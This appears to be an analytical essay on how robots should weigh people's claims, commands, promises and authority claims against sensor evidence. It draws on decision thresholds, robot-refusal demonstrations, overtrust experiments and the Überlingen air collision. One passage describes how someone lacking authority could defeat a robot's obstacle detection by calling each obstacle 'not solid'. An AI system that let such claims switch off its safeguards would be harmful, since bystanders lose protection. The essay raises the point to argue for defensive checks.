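A camera can't give a complete list of what is in a cupboard. GAVA's ρ accounts for an inconclusive look, but not for one that gives a wrong answer. Doctors have a similar problem with imperfect tests. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should rule out the disease without testing, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* adds that another test is useful only if its result could move the probability across the treatment threshold.

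The same reasoning applies to the stove. Suppose the robot's camera reads the dial as "off" 90% of the time when the stove is off and 5% of the time when it is on. If the robot is initially 95% sure the stove is off and the camera reads "on", that probability falls to 67%. When the family is staying in, the threshold for accepting the claim is 50%, so the robot would accept it whatever the camera showed, and checking would have no value even if it took no time or effort.

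When the family is leaving, the threshold is 91%, and an "on" reading would change the decision. Looking first has an expected loss of 1.72, including the loss from looking itself, compared with 3 for accepting the claim straight away. If glare meant that the camera recognised an "off" dial only 60% of the time, the expected loss of looking first would rise to 3.43, and the robot should find a better view or ask.

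Repeated looking also brings diminishing returns. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study software agents that can search records for a missing fact or ask a person. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the fact is in the records, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search then has a 40% chance of succeeding. If it fails, the second has a 33% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 25% chance. At some point asking becomes the better choice. A robot that keeps looking from the same spot should stop sooner, because its failures aren't independent.

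Replies are unreliable too, and Cheng and colleagues tried three levels of reliability. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, a mistake carries a penalty of 6, and asking a question carries a penalty of 1.75. Guessing then has an expected loss of 3. Asking has an expected loss of 3.94 if replies settle the question 45% of the time and are right in 80% of those cases. The expected loss falls to 3.07 when those rates are 70% and 90%, and to 2.01 when they are 95% and 98%, so with these penalties only the most reliable speaker is worth asking.

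As Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, GAVA also oversimplifies by following any reply that seems to settle the question, instead of combining it with what the robot already believed. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the stove is off and asks someone who is right 90% of the time. If it followed the answer, its chance of error would rise from 5% to 10%. If it used Bayes' rule instead, hearing that the stove is on would still leave it 68% sure that the stove is off.

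The rule also treats the reply as new evidence, even when it comes from the person who made the claim. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, point out that asking a person again, unlike rereading a noisy sensor, doesn't produce a different observation. Someone who misread the dial will probably answer "Yes" to "Are you sure?", but asking "Did you turn it off yourself?" is more likely to reveal something new.

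A robot may misinterpret a correct answer. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated a robot arm that fails at a task and may ask a scripted person what went wrong. When the reply used the same words as the robot's list of possible causes, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL chose the right cause 79% of the time. With more natural replies, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", this fell to 54%. A second model's accuracy fell from 77% to 48%, while two others barely changed. The η in GAVA's formula should therefore measure the speaker, the speech recogniser and the language model together.

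All this assumes that the robot notices when it lacks evidence. GAVA treats a claim as unknown until an observation confirms or refutes it, which is easy in a text simulator. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks whether the bathroom floor is wet. The robot has never seen the bathroom, but answers that the floor is dry. The best of the six models tested declined to answer 43% of the questions it lacked the information to answer, compared with 91% for people. Those models are more than a year old, so the gap may well be smaller now.

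### Mistakes that can't be undone

*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that an uncertain action may be worth attempting if the robot can reverse it, but the same uncertainty may be unacceptable if it can't. Suppose somebody says that a box of papers is rubbish. If the claim is false, shredding the papers destroys them for good, whereas the owner can bring back a box left by the front door. The robot doesn't need to become more certain about the claim if it can find a version of the task in which a mistake does less harm. GAVA's four responses don't include choosing a safer version of the task, but a designer could add it as a fifth.

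*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to ambiguous requests. In its method, REVOIR, a language model lists what the user might want, simulates the user's answer to a question and estimates how much better the resulting action would be. REVOIR asks only if the improvement is large enough to justify asking. In a question-answering test where users could correct the assistant afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions than the other methods, because it could also learn what the user wanted from a wrong first attempt.

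High stakes make the robot's probabilities harder to use. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, considers a robot that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. Carrying out an unsafe instruction costs 20, asking about a clear one costs 1 and asking about an unsafe one costs 2. If p is the probability that the instruction is clear and the only alternative is that it is unsafe, the robot should carry it out when

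20(1 − p) < p + 2(1 − p)

which means when p is above 18/19, or about 95%. Refusing a clear instruction costs 4, so the robot should refuse when p is below 40% and ask in between. These are instructions and not claims, but the arithmetic would be the same for a claim that the robot is about to act on.

A robot can follow such a rule only if it can tell 94% from 96%. A common way to measure a language model's confidence is to ask it the same question ten times and count the answers. But the ten answers are often identical, so a probable case and a nearly certain one get the same score. With two of the six model configurations that Derner tested, a system that relied only on this vote never carried out a clear instruction, because even a unanimous vote didn't reach the threshold. CATWAY avoided this problem by adding graded ratings of ambiguity, feasibility and risk, and it carried out none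 of the 142 unsafe test instructions. A home robot with a 98% threshold, as in the weekend example, would need even finer calibration.

### No time to look, or no business looking

When the smoke alarm sounds in HomeLoop's simulated home, the robot should consider the chance that an overheating pan catches fire while it checks. If there is too little time to look or ask, the robot can only accept or reject the person's claim, and its choice should depend almost entirely on how much harm wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting the claim would do.

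Suppose a robot is rolling towards a staircase, and falling costs 60 while stopping for nothing costs 1. If someone says "there's a step there", the robot should act on the warning whenever its probability is above 1/61, or less than 2%. If someone says "the path is clear", the robot should drive on only if the claim is more than 98% likely to be true. It should therefore act on a warning from almost anyone but be hard to reassure. (A shouted "stop" is a command and not a claim, so it needs separate treatment.)

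The robot can act on a warning without believing it. It can stop for a step and still keep in its belief state a 95% probability that the step doesn't exist. A bored child could then keep the robot standing still all afternoon with false warnings. The needless stops would add up, and after a few false alarms the robot should also lower the probability that the next warning is true. But that probability would have to fall below 2% before the robot should ignore the child, which seems right at the top of a staircase.

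In other cases the robot has time to check, but checking is dangerous. If someone says they smell gas, a robot with electric motors could ignite the gas by going to check, so it should take the person's word and help everyone leave. Even a 1% chance of an explosion with a loss of 1,000 would add 10 to the expected loss from checking. The rule handles this case well enough if somebody has accounted for the explosion beforehand.

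Intrusive checks fit the rule less well. Suppose a woman tells a care robot that she has taken her tablets, and the robot could find out by opening her handbag. A designer could assign this a large penalty, but the robot would still open the bag whenever the stakes were high enough, and the designer would have decided what her privacy is worth. It seems better to rule out opening the handbag unless she has agreed to it. GAVA already considers only looks that the simulator's legal commands allow. A care robot could similarly consider only looks that the person has allowed, with any exceptions for emergencies agreed in advance. Without permission, it can still ask, "Shall I check the pill box with you?"

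### What a question costs

A single number such as 1.75 leaves out much of the burden a question puts on the person answering it. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which a computer interrupted people either during a task or at natural breaks. People interrupted mid-task took longer, made more errors and felt more discomfort and anxiety.

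But waiting for a break has a drawback too. In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), 18 people tidied objects in a simulated home and taught a robot about them. In one condition, the robot asked questions through smart glasses during the task; in another, it asked them afterwards; and in a third, people decided what to teach. Eleven of the 18 liked questions during the task best, partly because the objects were still in front of them when they answered. Some found that the questions interrupted them, and some preferred to wait until the end. A robot usually can't wait that long to ask about a stove, but it can wait to ask where the cups belong.

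People may also stop answering. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) gave 140 people computer-maintenance jobs in a virtual office, where a delivery robot sometimes asked to be shown to a room. Across 1,260 requests, people gave the help it needed 29% of the time and ignored the robot 45% of the time. Busy people helped less, especially if the robot asked often, but how often it asked made no significant difference when people had free time. A robot whose model included both busyness and each person's general helpfulness asked less often than robots with simpler models, but received more help.

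This suggests a problem with an assumption in Rosenthal and colleagues' earlier model. The model gives each person an availability, an accuracy and a penalty for asking, but applies no penalty when the person doesn't reply, on the grounds that an ignored request didn't bother anyone. A robot using this model could pester people who rarely answer. If frequent requests make busy people less willing to help, then even an ignored request probably makes the robot less likely to get help later.

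*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) accounts for fatigue by making the penalty for a question high just after the robot has asked one, then lowering it steadily to a minimum. *Ask When It Pays* (2026), on robots that search for objects, instead gives a larger penalty to questions whose answers are more informative. That makes sense for measuring how much a robot manages on its own, but it would be strange in a home, where a person can say "it's in the top drawer" as easily as "it's upstairs somewhere".

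Wang and colleagues divide the burden of asking into the notification, the time the person spends answering, and the delay while the task waits. Separating them matters because an agent can send a question, carry on with other work and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The person is then notified but doesn't have to reply. A home robot could do the same by sending "Is the stove off?" to someone's phone while it goes to look. When several agents share one person, the best question to answer first depends on all those waiting. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that took this into account lowered the total burden by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

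### Do robots ask at the right time?

Pathak and Krishna calculated when their failing robot arm should ask a person what caused the fault. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 11, and asking first adds 3. The person's answers are scripted: 80% name the true cause, 15% are vague and 5% name a wrong cause. If the robot's own diagnosis has a 40% chance of being right, acting on it has an expected cost of 7.0, compared with 5.4 for asking first. At 80%, acting costs 3.0 and asking costs 4.8. The expected costs are equal when the diagnosis is about 59% likely to be right, and below that the robot should ask. If a question costs only 1, this threshold rises to 82%, and if a question costs 10, the robot should never ask.

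Pathak and Krishna tested six open models and found that the downside of asking a question had almost no effect on whether the models asked. Three asked about every failure, however large the downside, and a fourth asked about only 19% to 29% of failures, even when the downside was small. The models' stated confidence was no help either. One reported 50 out of 100 for every dropped object, and another reported 100. Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend basing the decision on each model's measured accuracy, not its stated confidence. The models were small, at 7 to 16 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better. But more reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased, apparently because the extra effort went into composing an answer.

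Some of the questions were also unnecessary because another of the robot's sensors had recorded the answer. A classifier using force data correctly identified why the arm had dropped an object in 99% of cases, but no image classifier got above 55%. Part of this gap comes from the design, since the simulator's images don't show any of the causes, which were a weak grip, a heavy object or a slippery surface. Still, when the researchers gave the models a ten-line summary of the force data, four of the six did better than always naming the most common cause. None had done so from images alone. A robot should check what its other sensors recorded before it asks a person.

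A robot can also learn from experience when to ask. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a policy on 134 simulated missions in which a robot exploring tunnels sometimes got stuck. The network also had to predict how well the robot would do alone and how much a person's help would achieve. Twenty people then supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors while checking its object detections. With the learned policy, the robot asked for help 10.7 times in ten minutes, compared with 17.0 for a rule that raised an alert whenever the robot stopped or made no progress. It explored 678 square metres, compared with 596 under the rule, and people reported a lower workload.

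People also reported a lower workload with either kind of alert than with none, because without alerts they had to keep watching the robot themselves. So a robot that never asks isn't necessarily less trouble than one that does. If it silently accepts some claims about the stove and rejects others, its owner may end up checking the stove every time.

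## When a statement is a command, a promise or a claim to authority

Unlike the claim "the stove is off", the command "turn off the stove" can't be true or false, so a robot has to decide whether to obey it. That depends on who is speaking and what the action would do. A robot may have good reason to believe someone it has no duty to obey. *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022) gives the example of a stranger in a supermarket who tells a shopping robot to take another aisle because this one is blocked. The stranger has no authority over the robot but can see the aisle, so the robot should probably go another way. The robot's owner has the authority to send it anywhere in the shop but may be wrong about where the rice is.

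Many commands also rest on a claim that the speaker never states. Robohub's *Why robots need to be able to say 'No'* (2016) gives the example of a forgetful owner who tells a care robot to wash the "dirty clothes" just after they have come out of the washing machine. Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"* describes a distracted owner who thinks the robot has reached the dining table and tells it to pour olive oil. The robot is still in the kitchen, so it pours the oil onto a hot stove and starts a fire. Because both owners are entitled to give these orders, a robot that checked only the speaker's authority would miss both mistakes.

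### The robot at the table edge

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, built a system that lets a small humanoid robot refuse commands and explain why. They list five conditions that a command must meet before the robot accepts it:

1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do it.
2. Capacity: the robot is physically able to do it.
3. Priority and timing: the robot can do it right now.
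4. Social role: the robot's relationship to the speaker obliges it to do it.
5. Permissibility: doing it violates no principle.

The fourth and fifth conditions come together in one rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Here α is the robot and φ is the goal. The robot adopts a goal if it has an obligation to pursue it and no permission not to. Obligations come from the speaker's role. A supervisor can create one for ordinary goals, but some goals are reserved for an administrator. Permission to refuse comes from danger. If an action could possibly harm anyone, including the robot, it counts as unsafe, and the robot may refrain from it. A further rule connects the table edge to harm:

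no support ahead ∧ no exception ⇒ moving one metre forward could harm the robot

These rules contain no probabilities. If any rule permits the robot to refuse, it refuses, so even a tiny chance of harm would be enough. But the robot only recognises the harms that its designers wrote rules for. Ackerman notes in *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* that an action counts as acceptable if the robot has no information that it is dangerous.

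In the demonstration, the robot sits and stands on command near the edge of a table. When the person says "Walk forward", the robot has no belief about the edge yet, so it accepts the goal and starts its walking routine. The routine switches on the sonar, which detects no surface ahead. The software marks the goal as failed and stores "no support ahead" as a belief, which the robot gives as its reason for refusing. When the person repeats the command, the stored belief triggers the safety rules, and the robot refuses before starting the routine. The person then says "I will catch you", and the robot answers "Okay." When the person next says "Walk forward", the robot steps off the table.

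The promise doesn't contradict the sonar reading, because the person also accepts that the table ends there. It gives the robot an exception to the rule that stepping off an edge causes harm. The robot should therefore drop the conclusion that this step will cause harm, but remain exactly as sure of the edge as before. If it treated the promise as evidence against the edge, it might later walk off the same table with nobody there. The exception should also cover only this step, while this person is standing there.

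Briggs and Scheutz don't explain how the software turns "I will catch you" into an exception, or why the sonar check that stopped the first attempt didn't stop the last one. The demonstration therefore shows what such a system should be able to represent, but gives little guidance on which promises the system should accept.

### An obstacle that isn't solid

Gephardt Daily's *'I'm Sorry, I Can't Do That'* describes a companion demonstration in which another robot refuses to walk into a wall of stacked objects because there is an obstacle ahead. The person explains that the obstacle is "not solid", and the robot walks through it, knocking it over. Again, the person's statement does not actually conflict with the sensor reading, since the person agrees that something is in the way. But "not solid" is a claim about the present that the robot could test with a gentle push, whereas no measurement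 at the table edge can establish that someone will catch the robot a moment later.

In the third demonstration, a person asks a robot to switch off its obstacle detection. Armbrecht reports in *What if robots learn to say no?* that the robot answers, "You are not authorized to do that." Whether the path is clear doesn't matter here, because the person could be right about every object in the room and still lack the authority to turn off the detector.

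These demonstrations reveal a gap in the design. A person without the authority to switch off obstacle detection might get the same result by telling the robot that each obstacle isn't solid. The robot would keep its detector running but ignore what it found. A robot that checks authority for commands also needs some check on claims that have the same effect as a forbidden command.

The system that Scheutz and colleagues described in 2022 has such a check. A robot without rear sensors refuses to walk backward, and the person tells it that the area behind it is safe. The robot replies that it can't know this "because I do not trust you." It accepts a claim it can't verify only if the speaker is on its list of trusted people. This stops strangers from overriding the refusal with a false claim, but it doesn't account for what the speaker can see. The robot can still back into a wall because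 a trusted person was facing the other way, even if a stranger with a clear view warned it. Reliability estimates that depend on the subject and on where the speaker is standing, which the robot already needs for ordinary claims, would work better here too.

### What a promise is worth

The philosopher Richard Moran argues that telling someone something is different from giving them evidence. Muddy boots in the hall are evidence that someone has been outside, whether or not that person meant to reveal it. A speaker who says "I've been outside" offers an assurance and takes responsibility for its truth. On this view, the hearer's reason to believe comes partly from the speaker taking that responsibility. A promise seems to fit this view especially well, because the speaker largely controls whether it comes true.

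Jennifer Lackey has objected to views of this kind on the grounds that taking responsibility for a claim doesn't make it more likely to be true. A person with slow hands can sincerely promise to catch the robot and then drop it. Robots raise a further difficulty, because a friend who breaks a promise to you has wronged you and owes you an explanation, but it's doubtful that anyone could owe this to a machine.

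The robot's owner, however, can hold the speaker responsible. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user who overrides a robot's refusal should show that they have the authority to do so and agree to accept liability. Accepting liability also gives the robot some evidence that the speaker's assurance is sincere, since people are more careful when they will have to pay for the damage. But it does not make the speaker react any faster, and it means little if the speaker is a passer-by who cannot be found afterwards.

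The robot can estimate the rest from what it sees, such as whether the person is close enough, has both hands free and is looking at it. The robots in these demonstrations weigh about four kilograms, so most adults could catch one, but a toddler probably couldn't. Suppose 95% of people who make this promise mean it, and 90% of those who mean it succeed. The robot would still fall about one time in seven. It would be better for the robot to ask the person to take hold of it before it steps off, so that it can feel their hands and no longer has to rely on a promise.

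*Sorry, I Can't Do That* leaves this option out, because its robot either accepts a command or rejects it. *When Robots Say No* (2025) includes a similar option. In one scenario, a supervisor orders a robot to lift a crate that is too heavy for it, and the robot can refuse and offer to bring a dolly instead.

### "I'm allowed to"

A claim to authority is a statement of fact, so the person making it may be lying or mistaken. In one example from *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"*, an elderly woman dozes off on a park bench, and a prankster orders her care robot to go and buy him a pizza. A robot that obeyed everyone would go and leave her unattended. Programming it to obey only her family would keep it with her, unless the prankster said he was her grandson and the robot believed him.

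"I'm her grandson" needs more support than "the path is muddy", because accepting it would make the robot obey whatever the man said next. Believing him on his word alone would also defeat the purpose of checking authority. The robot should check the claim against something he doesn't control, such as a list the woman approved earlier. Even this can fail, because someone could imitate a trusted person's voice, as Scheutz and colleagues point out. They add that a robot would make this easier if it told strangers whom it trusts.

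A person who may generally give a robot orders may still lack the authority to give a particular one. In another of their demonstrations, such a person asks a robot for a mug that belongs to someone called Ravenna. The robot refuses and explains that it needs her permission. If the person replied "She said I could", the robot would have to decide whether to believe that Ravenna had given permission. The person's word is probably enough for a mug, but the robot should ask Ravenna before handing over her medication.

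Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, describe a case where the speaker clearly has authority but the command leaves out necessary detail. A contractor asks a robot for one more plank for the floor, and it rips a board off the neighbour's fence. The contractor's authority to ask for a plank doesn't mean the robot may take any plank within reach.

### Stop and go

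"Stop, there is a child" and "go, it is clear" each combine a command with a claim. As with the warning and the reassurance at the staircase, the robot should need much less evidence to act on "stop" than on "go" when a collision would do far more harm than a short delay.

Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a user shouldn't be able to override a refusal that protects other people, because nearby workers can't consent to a risk as an operator can. For the same reason, people near a robot should be able to stop it without proving who they are. A person who says "go" may endanger someone else, so the robot needs to confirm both that the speaker is allowed to give the order and that the way is clear.

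Their example is a robot guide dog at a pedestrian crossing. The light is green and its blind owner says "go", but the robot refuses because a driver is running the red light. They hold that the owner should not be able to override the refusal in this case. But they also propose that users should generally be able to override refusals that protect only themselves, and the owner seems to be the person most at risk. One way to reconcile these positions is to let users override a refusal only if they know about the danger. An owner who says "go" because the light is green hasn't accepted the risk from a car they don't know about. The robot should tell them about the car, and even then it might be right to refuse, since the driver and any passengers could also be hurt.

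A robot that stops too readily can also cause harm. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a nurse robot that refuses to fetch one patient a glass of water because another is showing signs of cardiac arrest. If the thirsty patient shouted "stop" and the robot obeyed, the other patient could die. A guide robot that stopped whenever anyone told it to could leave its owner standing in the middle of a road. Letting go of an object can also be dangerous. Scheutz and colleagues' robot, holding a knife in the air in front of a person, refuses an order to release it because the falling knife could hurt someone.

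Mistaken stop commands would probably be more common than malicious ones. The robot may hear "stop" from a television, or from a parent talking to a child. If each false command causes a three-second pause and the robot hears one every ten seconds, it loses 30% of its working time. That hardly matters for a robot vacuum, but it could be serious for the nurse robot.

Refusing to go also has a drawback, because a robot that objects too readily could talk people out of good instructions. In an earlier experiment that Scientific American describes, a robot protested, for reasons unrelated to safety, when people told it to knock down a tower of cans that it said it had built. Of the 23 people who heard the protests, 12 left the tower standing, whereas everyone in a group whose robot obeyed without protest ordered it to knock the tower down.

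The asymmetry still seems right as a default, but it should depend on what stopping would do, not on the word "stop". Where standing still is safe, anyone should be able to make the robot pause briefly and look around. Keeping it stopped for longer should require either some sign of a hazard or authority over the task. Where standing still is dangerous, designers have to decide in advance what the robot should do instead. The guide robot could finish crossing, and the robot with the knife could lower the knife to a table before letting go.

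### The collision over Überlingen

These suggestions leave much to the robot's judgment. Aviation took a different approach after an accident in which a crew received contradictory instructions from a person and a machine. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard the two planes. Both carried TCAS, a collision warning system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

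Both crews first heard a traffic warning 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the air traffic controller told the Tupolev to descend quickly because of crossing traffic. As he finished, the Tupolev's TCAS issued a command to climb and the Boeing's issued a command to descend. A copilot on the Tupolev said that the system was telling them to climb. The pilot in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The controller then repeated his instruction, and the Tupolev kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS command and descended too.

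The controller didn't know about the TCAS warnings. He was working alone at two workstations, part of his conflict alert system was out of service, and he didn't hear the Boeing report its descent. He told the Tupolev crew that the Boeing was ahead to their right, when it was on their left. The copilot answered "Here on the left side!", so the crew had a sign that the controller was wrong about the Boeing's position.

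BFU concludes that the pilots took the instruction to mean that the controller had seen the problem and decided how to solve it. They treated his command as a claim about the situation, and when he repeated it, that seemed to confirm the claim. But the second instruction came from the same person with the same incomplete information, so it was hardly new evidence.

The written rules gave little help because they conflicted. The Tupolev's operations manual gave the controller the highest priority in avoiding collisions, but the operator's rules also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS warning. A letter on these warnings from the United Nations' aviation agency (ICAO, 2002) notes that, under training guidance from 1997, pilots were already supposed to follow the warning if it conflicted with a controller's instruction. In January 2001, two airliners had nearly collided over Japan after a similar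 conflict.

In October 2002, BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow the warning whatever the controller said before, during or after it. The revised procedures in ICAO (2003) require pilots to follow the warning even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre the opposite way. Warnings of a stall, windshear (a sudden change in the wind) or nearby ground take priority over this one. The CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now makes the same basic rule binding in the United Kingdom. Once a pilot reports manoeuvring in response to a warning, controllers must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the earlier clearance.

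ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) gives two reasons for the rule: the controller may not know about the warning, and the two aircraft receive complementary instructions. FlightGlobal reports a third reason, that the onboard system updates faster and more accurately than the controller's radar. The complementary instructions are the best argument for a fixed rule, because whether climbing is safe depends on what the other aircraft does. A crew that weighs the evidence sensibly can still cause a collision by being unpredictable.

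### Where a fixed rule is worth having

Few disagreements in a kitchen are like this. Nobody else is relying on the robot to act on its thermal camera readings, there is usually time to look at the dial, and the person may know things that the camera can't detect. Always trusting the sensor would also lead to mistakes about glass doors and black rugs. Fixed rules make more sense for two delivery robots meeting in a corridor, or for any robot that has only a second to avoid a person. Even then, the sensor must be reliable at that particular job, because a fixed rule that favours a faulty sensor will produce the same mistake every time.

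Slavkovik and colleagues describe several ways to build refusals into a robot. The simplest is a fixed list of commands that the robot always refuses, which is easy to explain but works badly in situations that its designers didn't foresee. The robot can instead check whether a command is feasible, safe, acceptable and efficient, but only when something triggers a concern, such as a low battery. It could also learn from sample commands which ones to check. Careful reasoning takes time, however, and Scheutz and colleagues suggest that a robot without enough time should either refuse or warn the person that it hasn't considered everything.

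Robot safety standards rely on fixed protections for the most serious hazards. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. Both use safety functions, such as stopping when a person comes too close, and require the equipment that performs them to be highly reliable. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 set a default of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By that measure, a spoken "it's clear" should release a protective stop only if everything from the microphone to the language model is about as reliable. The error rates that Mansoor and colleagues measured in a quiet room are far too high to meet that standard. A designer could still let speech trigger a stop in addition to the emergency button, since a missed word would leave the other protections in place.

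A home robot could combine both approaches by having a few protections that speech can't switch off and weighing claims case by case within those limits. The robot at the table edge would stay on the table whatever anyone promised, and the person would have to lift it down. The robot vacuum that mistakes a black rug for a drop could accept its owner's claim about the rug but still not cross it until she had marked it on the vacuum's map from her own account. That would take her a minute, but it would prevent a visitor from sending the vacuum down the stairs by telling it the stairs were a rug.

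## How people's trust in robots affects what they tell them

Suppose the kitchen robot is 90% sure that the stove is on and says so, and nobody in the room objects. How much this silence should raise the robot's confidence depends on how likely someone who knew better would have been to speak up. If the chance was 90%, silence is ten times as probable when the robot is right as when it is wrong, and the robot can now be 99% sure. If two thirds of people who knew better would have gone along with the robot anyway, silence is only 1.5 times as probable when the robot is right, and its confidence should rise to just 93%.

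People overtrust a robot when they rely on it more than its reliability warrants, and undertrust it when they rely on it less. Their trust is calibrated when reliance matches reliability. Overtrust makes a person's silence or agreement less informative, and undertrust makes their contradiction less informative. In the stove example, the statement "off" from the person at the stove had a likelihood ratio of 19.6. If that person distrusts the robot enough to contradict it one time in five without looking, they will say "off" 98% of the time when the stove is off and 24% of the time when it is on. The ratio then falls to about 4, the same as for someone calling from another room.

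Most experiments on trust in robots record whether people follow the robot. Few record what people tell it, so conclusions about how trust affects what people say are partly inferred.

### Following a robot that has just failed

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), the best-known study of overtrust, Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people through a building and then staged a fire with artificial smoke and alarms. The robot had just guided half of them badly, with mistakes that included entering the wrong room and driving in circles (Georgia Tech, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, 2016). When people opened the meeting room door and saw the smoke, the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed it, although they had come in through a doorway marked with exit signs.

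The researchers also tested variations with a few more people. In one, an experimenter told participants that the robot had broken down, and they still followed it later. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in. According to Georgia Tech, people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself.

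These people could have told the robot where they had come in, and half of them could have told it that it had just got lost. A robot that took their obedience as confirmation of its map would have been wrong about at least some of them.

Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people (*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*). A robot offered to lead them to a farther, less familiar exit, and 95% followed. This confirms that people readily follow robots in an alarm, but following a robot isn't overtrust if it has given no reason for doubt and knows a good way out.

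People behaved differently in an on-screen simulation. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, had a robot lead people in a figure of eight around some cubicles in a simulated office. When the emergency came, a crowd ran one way and the robot pointed the other. Only 12% of people followed a robot that gave no message. The crowd or the lack of real smoke may explain the difference. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, warns that researchers can't assume laboratory results will carry over to real emergencies, when people may react to a robot without considering how well it performs.

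Even in calm conditions, trust can depend on more than performance. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, had 80 students search a field for cubes with a robot dog. An attentive version followed them around, did a "happy dance" when they found a useful cube and hung its head when they didn't. Students who worked with an attentive dog that searched badly trusted its abilities about as much as students whose dog searched well. If the same holds at home, people may be less likely to tell a robot with a dirty lens that it is seeing poorly if the robot is friendly than if it is aloof.

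### Repeating what the robots say

Overtrust can also change a person's answer. Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, had people play a game with three small robots. Each player chose which of six drawings best matched a word such as "irony", and could then change the choice. In six of the 20 rounds, all three robots chose a different but plausible drawing. The 15 people who could see the robots' choices switched to the robots' drawing 29% of the time, compared with 6% for another 15 who couldn't see them.

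Most of the people who could see the choices said they had switched because the robots seemed clever or because a group is usually right. None mentioned peer pressure. When they switched and the robots turned out to be wrong, they went along with the robots in the next such round 29% of the time, compared with 55% when the robots had been right. Nobody switched in the round with the most obvious answer.

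Earlier experiments found that people did not conform to robots when comparing the lengths of lines, which is easy to do correctly. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025) used a more ambiguous task, in which people chose between two words that described a set of images about equally well. When two robots both disagreed with a person's choice, the person switched in about a quarter of the trials. Only 17 people took part, all from the building where the researchers worked, but the result fits the earlier pattern that people mostly trust what they can plainly see and defer to robots when they are unsure.

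People's answers are most useful to a robot on questions its sensors can't settle, such as what is in an opaque jar or who last used the oven. People are often unsure about these too, so their answers are the most likely to shift towards whatever the robot has just said. Having several devices in a household could make the problem worse. If a vacuum, a speaker and a care robot all take their information from one camera, a person may mistake their matching reports for independent evidence.

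The players in the game gave their first answers before they saw the robots' answers, which also suggests a remedy. To get independent evidence, a robot should ask "What's the dial set to?" before it says what its camera shows. It can then keep the first answer as evidence and give less weight to a later change of mind, which may only repeat the robot's own reading, as can happen when a person has read its screen. If the danger is immediate, such as a pan about to catch fire, the robot should give the warning first.

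### A remembered time and a recorded time

In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people videos in which a healthcare robot tells a user that it is 4 p.m. and time for their medication, but the user remembers that the medication is due at 5 p.m. The researchers asked the viewers to put themselves in the user's place. Of these, 113 said they would take the medication at 4, 53 said they would wait until 5, and the rest chose something else.

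Some viewers heard a robot that only stated the time, and others heard one that explained its records, including a change someone had made from an iPad through the family's shared account. The explanation made no significant difference to what viewers would do, but it changed what they thought had happened. Of the viewers who heard only the time, 50% blamed the user, usually for misremembering, and 5% thought somebody else had changed the schedule. Of those who heard the explanation, 22% blamed the user and 35% suspected that somebody had changed the schedule.

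The second explanation is much more useful to a robot. "My son was using the iPad yesterday" points to an entry it can look up, while "I must have forgotten" gives it nothing to check and makes its record seem more reliable than it is. Among viewers who blamed the user, 87% would have followed the robot, but so would 34% of those who thought somebody had changed its information. Those 34% would have taken medicine based on a record they suspected was wrong, and a robot that saw them take it might treat the record as confirmed.

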